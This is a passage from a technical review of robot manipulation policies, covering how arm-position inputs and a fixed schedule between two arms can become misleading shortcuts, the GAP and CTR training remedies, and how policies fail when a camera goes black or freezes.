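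None of the policies lost much in the training layout. The largest drop was on shirt folding, from 100% to 97%. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the policy without arm position averaged 94.5% and the policy with it 93.8%. A test in the training layout would therefore not have shown the difference.

Removing arm position from a policy's inputs also has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues warn that vision-only policies can be sensitive to the background and may need more fine-tuning after somebody moves the robot to another room. On two-armed robots, a change in the idle arm's camera image occasionally made that arm move unexpectedly.

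### Swapping policies for ten timesteps

Arm position may still be useful during parts of a task. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, looked for the moments when it does harm. They trained one policy on images alone and another on images and arm position, and the second did 15.8% worse.

They then had the vision-only policy perform a simulated assembly task, in which the arm picks up a part and fits it onto a base. For ten consecutive timesteps, they replaced its actions with those the other policy chose from the same observations. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving forward, but it noticeably lowered success when the arm had to locate the base or join the pieces. Lu and colleagues call these moments motion-transition phases, because the arm changes what it is doing and has to find a new target.

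The experiment shows when the damage occurs but not which sensor causes it. Joining two pieces leaves little room for error, so any weaker policy might do more harm at that step than during a free movement. Swapping in an equally weak vision-only policy would have tested this.

Another possible explanation is that the combined policy copied the last action, which would also hurt performance mainly where the motion has to change. This policy received five successive arm positions, which reveal the last action almost exactly. The vision-only policy also received five frames, but it had to infer the motion from pixels. The swap experiment cannot distinguish copying the last action from relying on the arm's current position.

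### Why the arm reading comes to dominate

Lu and colleagues' own explanation concerns the order in which the network learns. One encoder turns the images into features f_v, and another turns the arm readings into features f_s. The part of the network that outputs the action adds their contributions:

â = (ψ_s(f_s) + ψ_v(f_v)) · W + b.

Here â is the predicted action, ψ_s and ψ_v are the weights that first act on each set of features, and W and b are the weights that both share. With squared error, the gradient for the vision encoder's weights ω_v is

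2(â − a) · (∂â/∂f_v) · (∂f_v/∂ω_v).

The first factor is the network's current error, which is the same for both encoders. If the network has already used the arm readings to reduce the error from 1 to 0.05, each example changes the vision encoder about a twentieth as much as it would have at the start. The network learns to use the arm readings first because they are seven clean numbers (the hand's position, its orientation and the gripper opening). When the gripper closes, one of those numbers changes a lot, while the image may change by only a few pixels.

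This argument is incomplete. The arm readings can deprive the vision encoder of training signal only if they also fit the demonstrated actions during transitions. Otherwise, the error there would stay large and the encoder would keep learning where it is needed.

Malili's experiments suggest that they can. He used simulated tasks in which the policy received the object's position as numbers, with random noise added during training. The resulting policy combines the noisy reading with an estimate based on its other inputs, chiefly the state of the arm. It gives the reading a weight of

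α = V / (V + s²),

where s is the typical size of the noise and V is the variance of the error in the arm-based estimate. As the noise grows, α falls and the policy relies more on the arm.

On a task of fitting a nut onto a peg, diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise in the object reading responded to it only 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise. By the formula, they must have been estimating the object's position from their other inputs to within about 6.5 mm. A linear model fitted to the same demonstrations had an error of about 30 mm, so the networks extracted much more from the arm's state than the linear model did.

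That estimate stops protecting the policy from errors in the object reading once the policy controls the arm. Malili added a constant offset to the object reading. If the arm-based estimate still held, the hand should have moved by the fraction α of the offset. It moved farther in all 15 policies that passed his preset checks. If a camera image with only small visual cues acts like a noisy reading, a policy with cameras should also come to rely on the arm, but he did not test images.

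Lu and colleagues tested the vision encoder directly by freezing the encoder from the combined policy and training a new action head on its features alone. This policy succeeded in 61% of assembly attempts and 26% of threading attempts, in which the arm inserts a pin into a hole. Policies trained on images alone from the start reached 83% and 44%. Training with the arm reading had therefore made the visual features less useful.

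### How GAP holds back the arm reading

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), keeps the arm reading as an input but slows the training of its encoder. It first divides each demonstration into stretches of steady motion. For every step, the program computes the change in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening. It then measures how well that step matches the overall motion of its stretch. The main part of the cost is

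−cos(position) − α · cos(orientation),

where each cosine compares the direction of the step with the direction of the whole stretch. The constant α is 1 here and has nothing to do with Malili's α. A much smaller term covers the gripper.

A change-point detection algorithm places boundaries to minimize the total cost. Suppose the hand moves down for ten steps and then sideways for ten equal steps. Taken as one stretch, the overall motion is diagonal, each step is 45 degrees away from it, and the position cost is 20 × (−0.71), or about −14. With a boundary at the turn, every step points in the same direction as its stretch and the cost is −20, so the algorithm puts the boundary there.

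Motion changes gradually, so a hard boundary is too crude. GAP trains an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order, to predict boundaries from successive changes in the arm readings. Its training penalises errors less near a boundary. For each timestep, the LSTM outputs ρ, the estimated probability that the arm is in a transition.

While the policy trains, GAP scales down the updates to the arm encoder's weights ω_s:

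new ω_s = ω_s − λ · (1 − ρ) · η · gradient.

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. When ρ is close to 1, the arm encoder hardly changes. The vision encoder trains at its normal rate throughout. GAP applies the adjustment for the first 50 of 100 passes through the data and then trains both encoders normally.

The two-sensor example shows why a temporary change in step size can have a lasting effect. With equal step sizes, both weights grew from zero to 0.5. If the step size for sensor B is only 30% of the normal one, the weights stop at about 0.77 and 0.23. Restoring the normal step size afterwards changes nothing, because the training error is already zero. An error in sensor B still moves the command, but less than half as far as it would with equal step sizes. GAP changes which of the equally good solutions training reaches, but the imitation loss still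 does not penalize the shortcut.

The description of GAP is inconsistent about how the program adjusts the gradient, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce it. According to the text, the program adjusts the gradient at each timestep, but the printed algorithm averages ρ over a whole batch and applies one adjustment to all of it. Each batch contains 128 samples. If a fifth of all timesteps are transitions with ρ = 1 and the rest have ρ = 0, the average of a random batch will nearly always lie between 0.13 and 0.27. GAP then treats transitions and steady motion almost the same, and does little more than lower the learning rate for the arm encoder.

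The other inconsistency concerns λ. In the printed formula, a smaller λ slows the arm encoder more. But Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results at λ = 0.1 to gradients that were not reduced enough, and the collapse at large values to excessive adjustment. A factor such as 1 − λρ would fit their explanation.

### GAP against other remedies

Lu and colleagues compared GAP with five alternatives. Two were the vision-only policy and the plain combined policy, which joins the two sets of features. The third, MS-Bot, uses information about the stage of the task to guide how the policy combines its sensors. The fourth, the auxiliary-loss method, also trains the visual features to predict the next camera frames, to strengthen those features. The fifth, masking, hides the arm reading with a fixed probability during training.

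The table gives success rates in percent for the simulated tasks, averaged over five training seeds.

| Task | Vision only | Plain combined | MS-Bot | Auxiliary loss | Masking | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.8 | 78.4 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 94.2 |
| Assembly | 82.6 | 74.6 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 94.2 |
| Disassembly | 84.4 | 79.6 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| Push behind wall | 63.2 | 54.4 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 79.2 | 73.6 |
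| Bin picking | 63.2 | 48.8 | 69.4 | 54.4 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Hammer into drawer | 85.8 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 91.0 |
| Stacking | 65.8 | 54.6 | 69.4 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Threading | 43.6 | 33.2 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 53.0 |

GAP averages about 81% over the eight tasks, against 77% for MS-Bot, 73% for both masking and vision only, and 63% for the plain combined policy. Its lead over MS-Bot is small on several tasks and only one point on bin picking.

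Masking did better than GAP on the wall task, although Lu and colleagues write that GAP outperforms the other methods. In this task, the robot has to push a cylinder to a point behind a wall, out of the cameras' view. The point never moves, so remembering where the hand should go is a correct solution, and the arm's position is relevant to the task. Relying on a remembered hand position made the pen policy fail when the table moved.

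Across six real-robot tasks, GAP succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts, MS-Bot in 86, the auxiliary-loss method in 82, vision only in 76, masking in 70 and the plain combined policy in 52. The largest gain was on lifting a lid and pouring, where GAP succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts and MS-Bot in 10. For two-armed robots, Lu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each arm because the arms change motion at different times. Separate policies also make it harder for one arm's motion to become a cue for the other.

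GAP kept its advantage when the objects started in places outside the training range. On assembly, it reached 88%, compared with 78% for the vision-only policy and 62% for the plain combined policy. Under coloured lighting, the scores were 90%, 73% and 74% respectively. The plain combined policy no longer trailed the vision-only policy in this test, presumably because lighting doesn't affect the arm reading.

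Other results support the claim that GAP strengthens vision. When Lu and colleagues repeated the test of frozen visual features with GAP, success rose from 61% to 74% on assembly and from 26% to 41% on threading. The ten-timestep swap during transitions also caused much less damage with the GAP policy.

The evidence that the phases matter is weaker. When Lu and colleagues replaced their method of finding transitions with human labels, success on assembly fell from 96% to 83%. This suggests that the choice of timesteps matters, but if the program averages ρ over batches, different labels could also change the results just by changing the average. A version that slowed the arm encoder equally at every timestep would have been a useful control.

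GAP also works only within a fairly narrow range of settings. The plain combined policy succeeded at assembly 75% of the time. With GAP, success was between 91% and 96% for λ from 0.2 to 0.4, but fell to 77% at 0.1 and 70% at 0.8. Applying GAP for only 10 of the 100 passes gave 77%, and applying it for 90 gave 72%.

### Conflicting reports from Octo and HPT

Lu and colleagues began with a disagreement between two earlier projects. In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained a general-purpose policy on 800,000 robot demonstrations. They note in an appendix on what did not work that policies with proprioception "seemed generally worse". They suspected causal confusion between the arm's state and the next action, but gave no numbers.

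Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers*, found the opposite with HPT, a policy pretrained on data from many kinds of robots. On a real-world task of sweeping up leftovers, a policy trained from scratch succeeded in 27% of attempts without proprioception and 43% with it. A pretrained policy reached 63% when the researchers added proprioception only after pretraining, and 70% when they included it from the start. Only the first comparison shows the benefit of having proprioception, and it covers a single task.

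The two reports describe different tasks, amounts of data and networks, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. HPT converts the arm reading and the images into 16 vectors each before mixing them, and the way a policy combines its inputs can determine whether the arm reading helps or hurts. In Lu and colleagues' assembly task, joining the two sets of features gave 76% without GAP, while adding them gave 95%, compared with 82% for the vision-only policy. On stacking, adding them gave 49%, compared with 67% for vision only.

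Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Octo itself on four simulated tasks. Average success was 83% with images alone, 73% with arm position added and 90% with arm position and GAP. The drop reproduces the loss that Ghosh and colleagues reported, and the recovery with GAP suggests that the loss comes from how the network learns to use the arm position reading. Lu and colleagues didn't run a matching test on HPT's sweeping task, so the source of HPT's gain remains uncertain.

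Later comparisons found smaller effects. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, trained versions of π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks and changed only how the policy received the arm's state. Without the state, average success was 54.6%. Five ways of adding it raised the average by 1.1 to 3.1 points, but only the largest gain had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The version with that gain, which wrote the state into the text prompt, improved by 7 points on pick-and-place tasks but by less than 1 on knobs and switches. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) also found small gains, of at most 1.3 points, and notes that a policy with relative actions has less need for the arm's current position.

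The evidence on where the arm-position reading should enter the network is mixed. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) got its best results by feeding it to the vision-language model. The paper suggests that the 2025 results favoured removing the reading because those policies sent it directly to the action head, the part that generates actions, where it could reduce reliance on the images. But *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) found that feeding the reading to the action head made no difference, and that feeding it to the vision-language model as continuous values lowered performance. Converting it into words from the model's vocabulary gave a small gain.

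These comparisons mostly measure average success on standard benchmarks. The pen policies with and without arm position scored the same until the table changed, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of how much a policy depends on the reading.

### Removing the reading or restraining it

Removing arm position from the policy's inputs gives the stronger guarantee, because a policy cannot rely directly on a reading it never receives. It also leaves no setting to tune. This is reasonable when the cameras show the whole task, the actions are relative hand motions and the layout is likely to change.

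Removing proprioception is a poor choice when the arm's position contains information that the cameras lack, as in the wall task. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) also found that proprioception improved success when researchers erased the robot from the camera images, so it can partly replace missing visual information. GAP keeps proprioception as an input, but it makes training more complicated and the policy can still use the shortcut.

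Lu and colleagues' vision-only policy is the closest to a direct comparison, and GAP beat it on every task. But that policy lacked the two wide-angle wrist cameras, which made a large difference in the pen experiment. Lu and colleagues also varied the objects' positions in their demonstrations, which made the arm reading a less reliable shortcut. This may be why their plain combined policy still scored 62% on assembly with the objects in new places, while the pen policy fell to zero. They did not test GAP on demonstrations from a single fixed layout, where the shortcut is strongest.

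*SLA* (2026) randomly leaves out the entire arm reading from some training samples but keeps the images and the instruction. The policy has to learn to act from images alone, but it still receives the arm reading whenever it is available at run time. Lu and colleagues' masking baseline worked similarly and averaged about the same as vision only across the simulated tasks. It gained 16 points on the wall task, where the arm's position was needed, and lost about 7 on placing a hammer in a drawer.

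## Two arms that learn a fixed schedule

On a two-armed robot, one arm's position can become a misleading cue for the other arm. Suppose an operator always sorts the letters on the left with the left arm, then the letters on the right with the right arm. In every recording, the right arm starts when the left arm comes to rest, so a policy can learn to wait for the left arm to stop. The task doesn't require this order, since either arm could go first or both could work at once. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*, call this dependence spurious cross-arm coupling.

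The policy in the pen task never needed the arm-position shortcut, but a two-armed robot sometimes has to time one arm's movements by the other's. If one arm opens a drawer and the other puts an object inside, the second arm must wait until the drawer is open. Hiding each arm's state from the control of the other would remove this necessary dependence along with the accidental one.

### Habit or requirement

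Hu and colleagues separate the two kinds of dependence by asking what would happen if the arms made the same movements at other times. Take one demonstration, keep each arm's movements and their order, and let Ω* be the set of all schedules that would still complete the task. A relation r between the arms, such as "the drawer opens before the object goes in", is required if

r(s) = 1 for every schedule s in Ω*,

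where r(s) is 1 when the relation holds and 0 when it does not. If the relation fails in some workable schedule, it is only a habit of the demonstrator. The arm must insert the object after the drawer opens, but it can pick the object up before or after.

Demonstrations that all follow one schedule do not show which relations between the arms' movements are required. Recording more of them does not help, for the same reason that more data does not help when two sensors always agree.

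Such demonstrations are common. Hu and colleagues examined 716 tasks in four public datasets and judged that 266 allowed a different schedule, but only 9 of those had demonstrations with more than one clearly different schedule. *Co-VLA* (2026) likewise describes standard two-armed demonstrations as sequential or only loosely synchronised.

### Four relations between the arms

Hu and colleagues chose one simulated and one real task for each of four relations.

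In an independent task, neither arm depends on the other's progress. In Sort Letters and the simulated Sort Blocks, each arm moves its own objects to its own destinations. *Rethinking Bimanual Robotic Manipulation* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the arms must still avoid collisions.

In a shared-workspace task, either arm can go first, but both must not occupy the same region at once. In Organize Hardware, the arms handle separate items and have to take turns in one area. In the simulated Place Dual Shoes, they put down two shoes in overlapping space.

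Coordination tasks contain a phase in which the arms must move together. In Deliver Water, both arms serve the water with matched timing, but they can move independently when placing the bottles beforehand and returning to standby afterwards. In the simulated Scan Object task, the arms must hold a scanning position together.

In a prerequisite task, one arm creates a condition that the other needs. The drawer example is Put Object Cabinet, which has a real and a simulated version.

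How much a policy should depend on the other arm therefore varies within a task as well as between tasks. In Deliver Water, the policy should respond strongly to the other arm while serving and hardly at all before or after.

### Measuring the coupling in single actions

To test this, Hu and colleagues took 600 moments from Deliver Water recordings, spread evenly over the three phases. They kept one arm's state and observations fixed, replaced the other arm's, and measured how much the predicted actions for the first arm changed. The score is the average absolute change across that arm's six joints and gripper, with gripper travel converted to equivalent degrees.

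The tests covered ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0.5. When trained on demonstrations in which both arms start together, ACT changed its actions by 13.3 degrees while placing bottles, 5.8 degrees while serving and 9.8 degrees while returning. It responded least during serving, the only phase where the other arm mattered. Diffusion Policy and π0.5 also responded less during serving than in the other two phases on average.

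The other arm can influence a policy through its joint readings, its wrist camera and the main camera, which shows both arms. This probe changed the other arm's state and observations together, so it does not show how much each input contributes.

In *TAO-DA*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of joint readings alone by adding noise to the idle arm's seven joint values but not the working arm's. A policy with one action generator for both arms fell from 80% to 25% success when the left arm was working, and from 70% to 20% when the right arm was. A version with a separate generator for each arm stayed at 95% or above, but its working arm never received the noisy values. Even with only 20 trials per condition, the shared version's drop is too large to be chance. It shows that the idle arm's joint readings alone can disrupt the working arm, although random noise is a harsher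 disturbance than an unfamiliar schedule.

The evidence about the wrist camera is weaker. *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (2026) suggests that the idle arm's camera can distract a policy with a prominent but irrelevant view. In its experiments, the policy tended to attend more to irrelevant parts of the images during jerky attempts, but this doesn't establish what caused the jerkiness.

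Coupling can also arise where the policy produces its actions. In *SkillVLA*, Zhai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three skills per arm, always with the other arm at rest. π0.5 performed the single skills in 77% of attempts. It failed at all nine combinations of a left-arm and a right-arm skill at the same time, often moving only one arm. Zhai and colleagues blame predicting both arms' actions as one vector from a shared internal representation, which ties the arms together in the pairings found in the recordings.

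### Measuring the coupling in whole rollouts

For the tests on complete attempts, Hu and colleagues built five training sets from the same arm movements. In the first, the left arm always goes first. The second contains both orders, the third has both arms start together, and the fourth combines all of these schedules. The fifth comes from their method, Constraint-preserving Temporal Recombination (CTR), which spreads the relative timing of the arms over the whole workable range.

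Policies reproduced the schedule they were trained on. In the left-first demonstrations of Sort Letters, the right arm started an average of 17.1 seconds after the left arm. The policies started the right arm 14.5 to 20.3 seconds after the left arm.

The researchers then started π0.5 with the arms at different stages of the real task. The table shows success in percent. Each column heading gives the left arm's progress, then the right arm's, from 0 (start) to 1 (completion).

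| Training schedules | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 90 | 82 | 36 | 72 | 92 | 98 |
| Both orders | 92 | 0 | 18 | 50 | 96 | 88 |
| Start together | 92 | 92 | 54 | 52 | 42 | 28 |
| Mixed | 74 | 94 | 58 | 56 | 96 | 74 |
| CTR | 94 | 94 | 76 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

The three narrow training sets look equally good when the policies begin from the normal start. The set in which both arms start together produces a policy that fails most often when one arm has finished and the other has not begun, a state that never occurs in its demonstrations. But missing states do not explain every score. Neither the left-first set nor the set with both orders includes a moment when both arms are halfway through, yet one policy succeeded from that state in 82% of attempts and the other in none. Hu and colleagues do not explain this difference.

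They also paused one arm for four seconds during Sort Letters and timed the other. Because each arm has its own letters to sort, the pause should not affect the moving arm. With left-first training, π0.5's moving arm finished 5.12 seconds late, a delay longer than the pause. Training with both arms starting together reduced the delay to 2.56 seconds, and CTR reduced it to 0.25 seconds.

### How CTR changes the demonstrations

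CTR produces the missing schedules from existing recordings. The language model GPT-6 Astra writes one program per task to process the videos and robot data. The program divides each arm's recording into segments, such as picking up a letter, and lists the relations that the task requires between segments.

CTR then draws a new schedule at random. Each arm keeps its segments in the recorded order and at the recorded speed. If a required relation links two segments, their relative timing stays as recorded. All other segments can move in time, so work that the arms did one after the other may overlap or happen in the opposite order.

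For each moment t in the new schedule, CTR looks up what each arm was doing at the corresponding moment in the recording:

recorded time = u + (t − s),

where u is the segment's start in the recording and s its start in the new schedule. Suppose the left arm worked from second 0 to 10 and the right arm from second 10 to 18, and the new schedule starts the right arm at second 4. At second 6, CTR pairs the left arm's readings and action from second 6 with the right arm's from second 12. In the original recording, the right arm was still at rest when the left arm took that action.

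The main camera needs a new picture, because it never saw the arms in this combination. CTR cuts out each arm, together with any object it carries, and pastes both onto the background:

image = (1 − M_L − M_R) · B + M_L · F_L + M_R · F_R.

B is the background, F_L and F_R are the images of the two arms, and each mask M is 1 on its arm's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Where the arms overlap, the program determines which one is in front. It also uses a geometric model to check the distance between the arms, and rejects any schedule it cannot certify as collision-free.

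The remaining problem is that retiming inserts pauses. In the example, the right arm now stands still for four seconds only because of a random draw, and a policy trained to copy that would learn to hesitate. CTR therefore leaves artificial waits out of the action loss:

loss = Σ m · ℓ / max(1, Σ m).

Here ℓ is the policy's usual error for one action coordinate at one timestep, and m is 0 if that coordinate belongs to an arm in an artificial wait and 1 otherwise. While the right arm is in an artificial wait, the loss excludes its seven action values but still includes the left arm's seven. When the task itself requires an arm to hold still, that arm's actions still count. Training minimises the average of this loss over demonstrations, sampled schedules and short training windows. If the recorded schedule is the only one used and m = 1 throughout, this average is the ordinary imitation loss.

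CTR pairs the same arm movement with many stages of the other arm's work, so the other arm's progress stops predicting the action. In the two-sensor example, this corresponds to adding demonstrations in which the sensors disagree. Other researchers use invariance losses to penalise reactions to uninformative sensors, but CTR has no term that penalises a reaction to the other arm.

The list of required relations determines which dependencies CTR removes. CTR can generate demonstrations that violate the task if the program misses a requirement, and it leaves accidental coupling in place if the program lists a requirement that doesn't exist. Even with a correct list, some accidental timing remains. For example, if the object was always placed in the drawer two seconds after the drawer opened, CTR keeps that delay as well as the order.

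The wrist images may also preserve part of the old schedule. CTR does not redraw the other arm in these images, so that arm still appears at its recorded position, which a policy could keep using as a timing cue.

*Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) also shifts recorded segments in time, to remove the waiting caused by an operator being unable to control every arm at once. According to Hu and colleagues, that method selects one efficient schedule, whereas CTR samples many.

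### Results on eight tasks

The table compares training on both serial orders with training on CTR data. Each figure is the success rate in percent over 50 trials from the normal start.

| Task | π0.5 | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort Blocks (simulated) | 94 → 94 | 90 → 92 | 70 → 72 |
| Sort Letters (real) | 92 → 94 | 12 → 18 | 0 → 2 |
| Place Dual Shoes (simulated) | 38 → 38 | 26 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
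| Organize Hardware (real) | 8 → 16 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| Scan Object (simulated) | 62 → 70 | 4 → 10 | 0 → 2 |
| Deliver Water (real) | 78 → 92 | 14 → 34 | 20 → 26 |
| Put Object Cabinet (simulated) | 36 → 66 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 4 |
| Put Object Cabinet (real) | 92 → 98 | 54 → 68 | 32 → 38 |

CTR did better in 19 of the 24 comparisons, but in seven of those the gain was a single trial out of 50. Average success rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for Diffusion Policy, from 26% to 33.3% for ACT and from 62.5% to 71% for π0.5. The clearest gain was 30 points, for π0.5 on the simulated cabinet.

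No policy got clearly worse at either coordination task. The only decline was ACT's on Place Dual Shoes, from 13 successes to 10, which could easily be chance. No policy improved on that task.

CTR's advantage over the mixed set was larger when the arms started at unusual stages. On Sort Letters, π0.5's lowest score across the six starting states was 76% with CTR and 56% with the mixed set. On the simulated cabinet, the lowest scores were 56% with CTR and 48% with the mixed set, but 50 trials per state are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

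Two control experiments make it unlikely that the edited images produced the gains. Editing the camera images without changing the schedule left Sort Letters at 90% and lowered Scan Object from 68% to 62%. Removing the mask for artificial waits lowered CTR's results by 2 points on Sort Letters and 14 on Scan Object, so the mask contributes to the results.

Hu and colleagues also removed one region of arm timings, where the left arm was 20–30% finished and the right arm 70–80%, from the CTR data. Starting from inside that region, π0.5 succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 76% when trained on the full CTR data and 58% when trained on the mixed set. The region lay within the range of the training data, unlike the new table heights in the pen experiment.

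### When one arm should wait for the other

In the Deliver Water probe, CTR reduced ACT's response to the other arm from 13.3 to 2.8 degrees while placing bottles, from 9.8 to 1.1 while returning, and from 5.8 to 4.2 while serving. The serving response therefore went from the smallest of the three to the largest, as it also did in Diffusion Policy and π0.5. The probe provides no target for the serving response, so the decrease could mean either less useful coordination or less overreaction.

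Tests on real robots give more direct evidence that π0.5 trained with CTR still makes one arm wait for the other when the task requires it. Hu and colleagues closed the drawer just before the arm was due to insert the object. The policy trained on left-first demonstrations still tried to insert it in 98% of trials, while the CTR policy waited every time. In Organize Hardware, the arms entered the shared area together in 36% of trials after training with simultaneous starts, and in 4% with CTR. The CTR policies took slightly longer to resume once the way was clear (0.27 seconds against 0.01 at the drawer, and 0.15 against 0.09 in the shared area). The left-first demonstrations never showed an arm waiting at the drawer, so that baseline was easy to beat, and neither test included the mixed set.

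When two robots spread a tablecloth together and one pauses, the other should slow down or wait, which is the opposite of the right response to the pause in Sort Letters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that Collaborate*, tested this by briefly pausing one robot. When the policies had been trained separately, the other robot kept pulling until its partner lost its grip. Qiu and colleagues instead trained the first robot with a human helper, then trained the second alongside the already trained first robot. Finally, they ran both policies together while an operator corrected the first robot where coordination began to fail. Appropriate slowing and waiting rose from 47% to 70% of scored opportunities, and task success rose from 43% to 67%.

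If one arm pauses while the two are sorting letters, the other should carry on, but if they are holding the same cloth, the other should stop too. Whether a correlation between two sensor streams is spurious therefore depends on the task, and can't be determined from how strong the correlation is in the recordings.

This is a problem for methods that use the demonstrations to learn when the arms should communicate. SkillVLA gives each arm its own action generator and opens a connection between them when this lowers the imitation loss. The connection can also lower that loss by helping the policy reproduce an accidental schedule, so this criterion alone could keep it open when the task doesn't need it. Zhai and colleagues also use a pretrained vision-language model's estimate of how much cooperation the task needs, and they penalise unnecessary communication. Their policy succeeded in 51%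 of attempts at the skill combinations on which π0.5 had failed every time. On three cooperative tasks, it succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 47% for π0.5. Removing the connection reduced its success on the cooperative tasks to 17%.

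## Blocked and frozen cameras

A robot's camera can fail partway through a task if a worker's hand covers the lens or a lost connection leaves the policy receiving the same old image. A second camera could serve as a backup, but ordinary imitation training never teaches a policy to rely on it when the first fails, because both cameras worked throughout the demonstrations.

Suh and colleagues tested how policies cope with such faults in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T on LIBERO demonstrations, each once with arm position as an input and once without. All four policies received an instruction and two images, one from a fixed scene camera showing the table and the arm, and one from a camera on the wrist. During a test run, the program altered only one camera's images. In a blackout, every pixel is zero. In a freeze, the policy keeps receiving the image from the moment the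 fault began, while the simulated arm continues to move.

### Success with one faulty camera

The table gives success rates in percent when the fault lasts for the whole run. Each figure covers 450 runs, 150 from each of the LIBERO task groups Spatial, Object and Goal.

| Policy | No fault | Scene black | Wrist black | Scene frozen | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with arm position | 93.1 | 28.9 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
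| π0.5 without | 94.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with arm position | 98.7 | 51.6 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without | 97.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

All four policies did worse with a faulty wrist camera than with a faulty scene camera, and a frozen image hurt performance at least as much as a black one. The researchers trained each policy only once, so small differences between rows may come from chance in training.

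Most of the study's other simulated results come from the Spatial group alone, where one task is to pick up the bowl next to a cookie box and put it on a plate. With arm position as an input, π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of Spatial runs under scene blackout and 21.3% under wrist blackout, so the wide gap between the cameras in the pooled results does not appear in every group.

Suh and colleagues also trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of a real WidowX arm putting a block in a bowl. With arm position as an input, the policy succeeded in all 10 trials when the cameras worked normally, in 9 when the scene camera was black, and in 5 when the scene camera was frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera was black or frozen.

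### Why an old image does more harm than a black one

Suppose the hand is 10 cm from a bowl and the policy always commands it to move half the distance shown in the image. With live images, the hand moves 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, then 1.25 cm, and settles at the bowl. With a frozen image, every command is 5 cm, so the hand reaches the bowl after two commands and is 10 cm past it after four. A black image is unfamiliar to the network, which may respond badly, but it does not show an outdated distance that would keep the arm moving the same way.

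The recorded commands fit this account. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of these commands with the direction of commands in fault-free runs, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. In the first second of a wrist-camera freeze, the median cosine was 0.99 or higher, because the image was still nearly correct. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, it was −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T. Under wrist-camera blackout, it was still about 0.75 for both.

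Direction does not explain the whole difference. With a faulty scene camera, π0.5's commands drifted about as far from the normal direction under blackout (0.27) as under freezing (0.33). But the commands were smaller under blackout, at 76% of their normal size compared with 93% under freezing, so the arm moved less.

A policy that receives arm position could in principle detect a frozen camera, because the position reading changes while the image stays the same. But as in the two-sensor example, the demonstrations do not determine which input the policy should use when the two conflict.

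The effect of a fault also depends on when it begins. π0.5 with arm position succeeded in 69.3% of Spatial runs when the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, but in none when it froze at the start. Freezing the scene camera at the later point instead of at the start raised success only from 2.7% to 6.7%. This is probably because the policy needs current wrist images to line up the gripper's fingers with the bowl, and current scene images to find the plate.

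Another test measured which camera determined the action when the two disagreed. The researchers moved the target by 3 cm in one camera's image and compared the resulting change in the commanded motion with the change when the target moved in both images. When the hand was within 6 cm of the target, the wrist image alone produced 87% of the full change in π0.5, and the scene image alone produced 3%. At 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% and 38%, so π0.5 relies more on the wrist camera as the hand approaches. GR00T's weighting hardly varied with distance, and its wrist image alone produced about 90% of the change throughout.

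### Damage that success rates do not show

A robot that fails by standing still is safer than one that fails by sweeping the table clear. Suh and colleagues therefore recorded several kinds of physical harm besides success:

- contact with objects other than the target
- the displacement of such objects by more than 2 cm
- contact forces above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps
- joint speeds above the manufacturer's limit
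- drops of the target object

GR00T without arm position as an input gives the clearest comparison of the two wrist-camera faults, because it never succeeded under either. When the wrist camera was black from the start, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 18% of runs, and no run had a sustained high force. When the camera was frozen, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 90% of runs, and 33% had a sustained high force. π0.5 with arm position as an input displaced other objects in 5% of runs when the wrist camera was black and 43% when it was frozen.

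Failed runs last longer than successful ones, which gives the arm more time to do damage. For wrist-camera faults that began after the gripper closed, freezing led to excessive joint speeds more often than blackout, by 7 to 57 percentage points depending on the policy. Within the first 50 steps (2.5 seconds) after the fault, the difference was at most 5 points. A robot that stopped soon after the fault would probably have avoided most of the additional speeding.

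Suh and colleagues conclude that drops show the opposite pattern, with a blacked-out wrist camera causing more of them than a frozen one. The evidence is strong for policies that don't receive arm position as an input. Without it, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs under blackout and 6.7% under freezing, and GR00T dropped it in 42.7% and 6.7%. For policies that do receive arm position, the differences were only 2 to 3 percentage points, and their 95% intervals include or touch zero.

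The WidowX arm made unintended contact with something other than the block in two of the nine successful trials in which the scene camera's image was black.

### Erasing objects from one camera's image

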